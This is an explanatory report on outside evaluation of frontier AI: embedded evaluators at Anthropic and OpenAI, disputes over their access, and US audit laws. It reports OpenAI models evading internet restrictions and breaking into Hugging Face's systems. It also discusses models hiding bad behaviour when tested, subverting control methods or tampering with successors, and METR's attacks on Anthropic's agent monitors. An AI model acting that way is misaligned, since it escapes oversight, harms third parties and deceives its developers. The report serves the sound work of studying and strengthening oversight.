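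Developers often use a new model in their own work long before they release it. A misaligned model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do after an alert. An outsider who can only send questions to the model can't see these procedures. The model may also behave better than it normally would if it recognises that it is being tested.

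AI models can cause harm before they are released. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine a model's training as well as the finished model's behaviour. In a post listed among Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, it proposes that they study earlier checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the company's response to warning signs. An earlier checkpoint might reveal bad behaviour that the final model has learned to hide. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it gains if companies accept the argument, but its point about timing is hard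 to dispute after the Hugging Face incident.

### Two short pilots

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, which are AI models that do work for the company with little supervision. According to METR (2026), the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

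This is the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can find things a company has missed, but few people could examine it. METR gave its 26-page report to Anthropic, and only some of METR's own staff received a copy, with parts removed.

The second pilot followed the Hugging Face incident. In July and August, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what its agents had done. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The small team also had far too much material to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

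### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he called key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents these promises as part of a wider call by company leaders to pace the development of advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

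Evaluators quickly tried to define what the promises should mean. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company and keep editorial control. They have no other significant business with it, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
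- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
- The company cannot retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding would survive such a dispute.
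- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first condition still allows a flat fee from the company, so evaluators could face the same conflict of interest as New York's auditors.

OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it presented its November programme as fulfilling them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge, which he considers much stronger. On his reading, OpenAI could meet its commitments under the Accord and still fall well short of giving evaluators employee-like access.

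### The two arrangements, term by term

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, to internal systems | Selected models, data, documents and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Who sets the questions | METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments and made its own assessment | OpenAI and each evaluator agree on a scope, within which METR sets its own priorities |
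| Pay | Anthropic's position is that evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Redaction | For METR's November reports, Anthropic could remove non-public information and METR could say that it had | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how these affected their conclusions |

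*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the start of METR's arrangement with Anthropic on 16 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. The main difference is that METR has broad access by default at Anthropic, while each assessor at OpenAI gets the access its own assessment is supposed to need.

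METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did, and design its own experiments. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but the company will publish some of what it learns.

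Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from early December its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

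Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. By contrast, the public could not see what most of the New York auditors had asked for and failed to get.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This works against the purpose of embedding, because outsiders have no other way to test those models. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work.

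Transluce takes a disagreement over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the same committee, which it can also approach directly. Charnock and colleagues name Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body that could hear serious concerns.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

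### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They want to find out whether models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors.

Apollo had already turned this into a test of specific claims. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks earlier, it listed four things that a developer must be able to say with confidence if it is to continue safely. OpenAI's announcement uses nearly the same list:

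1. Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while the company was using them internally.
4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, the company would be able to detect it.

This partly solves the problem with METR's reviews of risk reports, in which Anthropic's own argument determined what METR looked at. Here Apollo drew up the claims first, and OpenAI has to provide evidence on each. But OpenAI still controls which evidence Apollo sees.

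That matters most for the first and third claims, which are about things that did not happen. A single bad training task or attempt at subversion would disprove them, but to support them Apollo would need to check almost everywhere one could have occurred. An evaluator with a small sample might therefore find a counterexample, but finding none doesn't provide much reassurance.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect dangerous reasoning. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not answer. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot request the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

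Under the agreement, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run. If the system's records show the gap, Apollo can report it. Without such records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, but cannot report what the engineer said.

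A fair reason for this rule is that employees make mistakes and sometimes speak about work they know only second-hand, and a company shouldn't have to answer publicly for every casual remark. But the case for the rule is weakest when an employee knows something that nobody wrote down, which is when interviews are most useful. METR used an interview in its 2025 pilot review to check Anthropic's written answers. At OpenAI, an evaluator who found a discrepancy this way might need the company's help to publish it.

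### The dispute over Apollo's access

Within three weeks of the agreement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company had intended to give, and accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

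If Meinke is right, Apollo could examine part of the first claim and very little of the other three. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was too narrow to assess the claims and was less than OpenAI had announced. Chen's word "initial" leaves open more access later. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said before the dispute that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

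The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". It seems to be the most useful provision in the agreement so far, because it lets readers discount a weak assessment before the results arrive. But Apollo's only real sanctions are to complain or leave, and leaving would mean one fewer evaluator working inside OpenAI.

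### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research institute GovAI, offer the most complete guide to designing these arrangements. They divide the design into seven questions, list the options for each, and recommend a starting point.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, alignment of models | At least all three |
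| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
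| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, an independent oversight body, a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government |

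The recommendations also put duties on the developer. If it refuses a request for information, it should have a specific reason and share it with the evaluator. After each report, it should publish a plan stating which recommendations it will follow, and then report on its progress. Without something like this, a company could host evaluators for years and accept their criticism without changing anything. Apollo similarly warns in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions about development.

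Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator working inside a company may see secrets unrelated to the assessment or discover something that creates legal trouble, and that staff have to take time from other work to help. They suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take home, and making them wait before they join a competitor. But a company may be able to show evaluators more on its own premises than it would send them, because it can control the computers they use.

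Amodei's promise of an ongoing arrangement is close to the paper's recommendation on duration, which would allow Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months only as a temporary step. The recommendations are based on two small pilots and on experience in other industries, so nobody has yet tested whether evaluators with continuous access find more problems than evaluators who make a well-timed visit.

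### The first results

METR's two documents of 5 November on automated research, described in the previous section, are the first published results to draw on its wider access at Anthropic. They suggest that better access can sharpen an evaluator's conclusions, but the redactions meant outsiders had to take more on trust.

Results from OpenAI will take longer. Transluce's six weeks will not end before January 2027, and Apollo was still negotiating its access in early December.

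### Ties, money and small teams

Gyges's complaint about METR's social ties with AI companies applies even more strongly to evaluators who work in a company's office. An evaluator who eats lunch with a safety team for months may find it awkward to write that the team's work is poor. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company from an assessment. These rules can deal with shares and job offers, but not with friendship. Embedding several organisations helps more, because their evaluators are unlikely to all be friends with the same staff.

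OpenAI can also reject individual members of Transluce's team. It is supposed to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns, but this still gives the company some power over who assesses it.

Goodfire has the most obvious commercial conflict of interest of the four. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives but thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is harder to count as independent assessment because the main readers are the people whose work Goodfire is examining. Apollo has a milder conflict because it has worked with OpenAI before on testing the company's methods for preventing scheming, and now has to judge how well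 the company prevents it.

Team size is a simpler limitation. Six people cannot read everything that a leading developer's agents do in four months, and the Hugging Face investigation showed the problems with having unreliable AI do the reading. More money would help, and METR has raised a good deal. Charnock and colleagues expect companies will need to involve several organisations anyway, because no single team has all the necessary expertise.

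### Access and redaction

Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear power, banking and meat production all have on-site inspection. Government inspectors in those industries have a legal right to be there. Embedded AI evaluators are there by invitation, so a company can narrow their access, as Apollo says OpenAI did, or decline to invite them back. For this reason, the AI Evaluator Forum wants its conditions codified and enforced. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate advanced models and that the industry can stay safe by hosting outsiders. That position is hard to defend if the outsiders report that they can't see enough.

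Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to an October Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The worry is reasonable, because evaluators hold more secrets as their access grows and are also targets. Attackers stole a key to public models from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

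Protecting trade secrets justifies removing a detail about training, but not hiding that the detail changed the evaluator's mind. The agreements mostly allow this disclosure, and METR, Apollo and Transluce can all tell readers when redactions matter to their conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is much broader, because it covers harmless facts as well as sensitive ones.

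### The dismissed researchers

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) connects the three with the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

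The three researchers denied mishandling anything. In an open letter on 8 October, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI a week earlier. OpenAI replied the next day that there had been a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company says they broke its rules for handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Either way, AI companies alone decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

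An agreement that authorises employees to speak to evaluators should make these conversations safer than informal ones, but the attestation rule could discourage them. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something an employee said, OpenAI learns that someone said it, and on a small team it may be easy to guess who. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators.

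## US state laws that approve auditors or require audits

METR and Apollo can work inside AI companies only because the companies invited them. In 2026 several US states passed laws about outside assessors. California will approve and register assessors but won't require developers to hire them. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, who won't need the state's approval. Connecticut will let a company that passes a check by an approved assessor use the result as evidence if someone sues it.

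| Law | Passed or signed | What it does | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Makes large developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved assessors | October 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Makes large developers hire an auditor every year | January 2028 |
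| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Lets the state designate expert assessors | State must set the criteria by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | Makes auditors register with the state | January 2029 |

### SB 53 and self-written frameworks

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies on self-assessment. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties are for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

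The company writes the framework itself, so it decides which abilities would make a model too dangerous and which safeguards are enough. The framework has to describe how the company uses third parties, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the company only has to describe its own policy and isn't obliged to have an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes the same approach. A company that ignores its framework breaks the law, but neither state requires an outsider to check compliance.

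### What an independent verification organisation must show

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate a person, company, university or nonprofit that audits AI as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, and the agency has another year to settle the details.

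The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says what an applicant must submit: its qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's criteria, and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also supply any documents the agency needs to verify these claims. When the agency writes its criteria, it must at least consider whether an IVO does the following:

- It can assess the risks of an AI system or model in operation, and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment.
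- It has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise.
- It manages conflicts of interest. The assessed company may pay it a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.
- It doesn't depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control.

An applicant that wanted to assess CV-screening tools would therefore tell the agency how it measures bias, and the agency could reject a method it didn't find credible. But the law doesn't define fairness or set a pass mark, so a developer could hire an IVO whose definition suited its tool.

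An earlier version would have given the state a bigger role. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a new commission would have published two kinds of standard for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. IVOs would have judged whether a system went well beyond the minimum. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two kinds of standard. The agency must still convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. Until these groups have done so, IVOs will largely use their own.

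The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider whether the IVO failed to follow appropriate standards, misrepresented something important, had conflicts of interest that impaired its independence, kept poor records or had cybersecurity lapses. It must also consider any conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. This ground could cover an IVO that approved an obviously dangerous system, although the law doesn't mention that case.

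Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to include the IVO's findings, so legislators may not learn how many systems failed its tests.

SB 813 states that nobody has to engage an IVO or have an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, but it offers a small incentive to have one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

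### Covered AI audits and the 2029 registry

Both California laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs "for compliance with state law". An audit of whether a developer has the procedures to follow its SB 53 framework would qualify. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports probably would not, because METR mostly judges whether an argument is convincing, which California law doesn't require.

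From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the agency. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires an auditor to list the California laws it audits against, its certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency will publish this information with a registration number and a statement that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. The law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it, so registration is a much weaker signal than designation as an IVO.

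Registered auditors have to follow rules on independence. They can't audit their own work, or audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable fee doesn't count as such an interest. Someone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit can't audit it for 12 months. Auditors also can't seek or negotiate a job at a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the law banned them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped this, so they can apply as soon as the audit ends.

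The audit report must explain its results and suggest fixes where appropriate. It must also list anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. An auditor who hid the kind of gap in demographic data that was common in New York could lose approval. But the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General.

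The law automatically treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting its independence and expertise requirements. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have far more experience with independence rules than AI evaluators do, but their professional standards weren't written for testing AI models.

### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

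Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Each large developer must hire a third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this goes significantly further than California or New York.

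The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks, public reports and related disclosures. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. For example, a framework might say that the company will test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a senior executive must approve the results before release. The auditor would check whether the tests and approvals took place. The auditor could also say that the company had set its danger threshold far too high, but the company would still have complied.

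This check is still useful because Gomez and colleagues found little sign that anyone was already doing it. The Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define a financial interest. A shareholding would presumably count, but it's less clear whether a large consulting contract would.

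Unlike EU member states, which approve notified bodies, the state doesn't approve auditors in advance, so each developer decides who qualifies and risks the Attorney General disagreeing. Developers may have few candidates to choose from. Latham & Watkins warns that traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence.

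The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor has a legal right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read these versions on its premises and can forbid notes or copies.

Employees may still hesitate to talk to the auditor. The law protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor among those recipients.

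Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it can't withhold the whole report, which Anthropic could have done with METR's reviews in the spring. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. They may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding, because the law entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions, even if they ask for more.

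The emergency management agency can fine a company that doesn't file a yearly statement about its ownership and contacts, but only the Attorney General can sue a company for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. Either violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues think one of the more thorough outside audits would cost roughly the same amount, so developers will probably worry more about the publicity than the penalty.

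### Connecticut's incentive to volunteer

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as HB 5222, creates a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Under it, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers don't have to use them.

The applicant proposes most of the criteria. It names the harms it wants to prevent and, for each risk, defines an acceptable level, a way to measure the risk and a target. It must also explain how it will keep checking a model after verifying it. For example, an applicant could propose to verify that chatbots give dangerous medical advice in less than a set share of test conversations. The department then decides whether to approve the programme.

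A company whose model passes can use the verification as evidence if a private party sues it for personal injury or property damage caused by the model. For example, if a user followed a verified chatbot's advice, fell ill and sued, the verification could help persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care, though it would not guarantee a win. The evidence is admissible only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved. The company can't use it if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction the IVO required, or if the Attorney General or a state agency brings the case.

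Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs and sponsored SB 813, calls this a "meaningful market incentive". The incentive may well work, because lawsuits over a popular product could cost far more than verification. But it rewards companies for passing, which gives them a reason to look for the most lenient of the five IVOs.

Connecticut partly addresses this by letting the department suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The department can also act if the verification process is ineffective or misleading. An IVO with low standards might therefore attract customers for a while and then lose its whole business. The IVO must also reassess a model after a material change to its training data, setting or intended use.

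The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, with help from the University of Connecticut. The programme will be little more than a year old by then, so there will have been hardly any time for a verified model to cause harm and for the resulting lawsuit to reach court.

Other states are further behind. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Virginia has commissioned a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be useful, and an Ohio bill would let the state's attorney general license them.

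### Federal bills

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said states had to act because the federal government was "unwilling to step in", as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Newsom also called for national rules.

Two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a draft of such rules on 4 June. Under their Great American AI Act, IVOs would audit developers of frontier models twice a year. The IVOs would be licensed mainly by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kalkar and colleagues note that the act would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This might persuade more organisations to take on the work, but it would also protect careless IVOs.

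The draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, which could stop Illinois from requiring its first audits in 2028. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

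On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. In a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors say that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would therefore probably override at least part of the Illinois law.

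Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described federal legislation as stalled in September and expected more states to copy California in 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Illinois can let developers follow a future federal law instead of its own rules if that law requires audits and incident reports at least as strict as the state's. The voluntary federal review of new models that President Trump ordered in June doesn't include such an audit.

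### Is auditing ready for regulation?

Supporters of state rules often compare AI audits with financial ones. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition said at a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405 that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI, according to Citizen Portal.

OpenAI, one of the companies that would be audited, backed the Illinois bill although industry trade groups opposed it, according to da Costa in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. This is consistent with OpenAI's resistance to government-led oversight, because the company chooses a private organisation as its auditor under the Illinois bill.

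Anthropic now favours stricter testing requirements than it did in 2024, when it argued for developing third-party testing gradually because nobody yet knew what standards would work. In June 2026 Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and called for compulsory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. An accompanying proposal from Anthropic would make reviews like METR's compulsory. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and publish its own view of the risk. This goes well beyond the Illinois law, under which the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own rules.

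The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, opposed California's registry in its letter *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* records the group's concern that AI auditing is still developing and that audits are expensive. The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill "premature" and argued that a registry without objective standards for judging auditors would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust".

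The Chamber's concern is reasonable, because a registration number may look like official approval, as the CE mark can, and few customers will read the disclaimer. The final law addresses this by delaying the start until 2029 and requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for some being unavailable. But waiting for mature standards has a drawback, because auditors learn what the standards should contain partly by doing audits, as New York's experience suggests.

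The argument about expense is weaker because neither California law requires anyone to buy an audit, and Illinois requires one only of companies with revenue above $500 million.

### Ordinary uses of AI

Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs but worry that lawmakers are designing them around catastrophes. The Illinois law is about incidents in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Both federal proposals also focus on catastrophic risk. A CV-screening tool that unfairly rejected thousands of women would fall far short of the Illinois threshold.

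They worry partly that, if frontier developers are the main customers, evaluators will learn to answer those developers' questions, using methods and access arrangements that suit the developers. A hospital or employer that wanted to know how a tool affects its own patients or applicants might then struggle to find a qualified evaluator. This could affect many organisations. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function.

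The strongest argument for a narrow remit is that good evaluators are scarce, so it makes sense to use them first where a mistake could kill many people. Ordinary uses also have other protections, such as discrimination law and medical regulation. Kalkar and colleagues accept that existing oversight is sometimes enough and that many AI tools don't need an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues also work for evaluation organisations that could get more work if the remit were wider. Still, New York's experience suggests that applicants don't learn much about the tools that reject them under discrimination law alone.

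The criticism applies less to California and Connecticut, whose IVOs can assess any kind of AI system or model. But both schemes are voluntary, and the developer of a CV tool has little reason to take part. The advantage that Connecticut offers developers in court covers only claims of personal injury and property damage, which would probably exclude a rejected applicant's discrimination claim.

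## How the arrangements compare, and what independence requires

The table shows who does what in each of the eight arrangements. The US state laws differ, so the last row names the state where necessary.

| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who decides that a system is in scope | Who assesses | Who pays | Access to evidence | What the public sees | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
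| ALTAI | EU expert group | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | Its own records | Nothing, unless it chooses to publish | The organisation |
| Internal audit and ISO/IEC 42001 | The company, ISO and IEC | The company | Its own auditors, a certification body | The company | Staff and records, but only a sample for the certifier | Usually just the certificate | Managers or the board; the certifier can withdraw the certificate |
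| Canada's AIA | Treasury Board Secretariat | The department, under the Directive | The department, with peer reviewers from level II | The department | Reviewers see documents, and the model "where possible" | The AIA, and a review or summary | The officials who approve the system |
| EU AI Act | EU law and standards | The developer, subject to later checks | Usually the developer, sometimes a notified body | The developer | Notified bodies see the full file and can inspect data | A database entry | Notified bodies, national authorities, the AI Office |
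| New York's bias audits | The city | The employer | An auditor whom the employer or vendor hires | The employer or vendor | Whatever data they supply | Selection rates and impact ratios | The employer, or a court if an applicant sues |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR as reviewer | Anthropic, though METR has its own funding | Unredacted text, some data, answers to questions | A redacted report and METR's review | Anthropic |
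| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within an agreed scope | The company and the evaluators | METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | Like an employee's at Anthropic, selected material at OpenAI | Reports, after redaction | The company |
| US state laws | Illinois: the state and the developer. Connecticut and California: largely the assessor | Illinois: fixed thresholds. Elsewhere: the company | A private auditor or IVO | The company | Illinois: everything reasonably necessary | Illinois: a summary and a redacted report | Illinois: the Attorney General, if the company broke the law or its own framework |

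In nearly every row of the table, the organisation being assessed either carries out the assessment itself or chooses who does. The main exceptions are in the EU AI Act. A market surveillance authority assesses some biometric systems intended for police use, and the AI Office arranges the assessment of certain systems that companies build on their own models, though the developer still pays for it. No private assessor in the table reaches the fourth and most independent step of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

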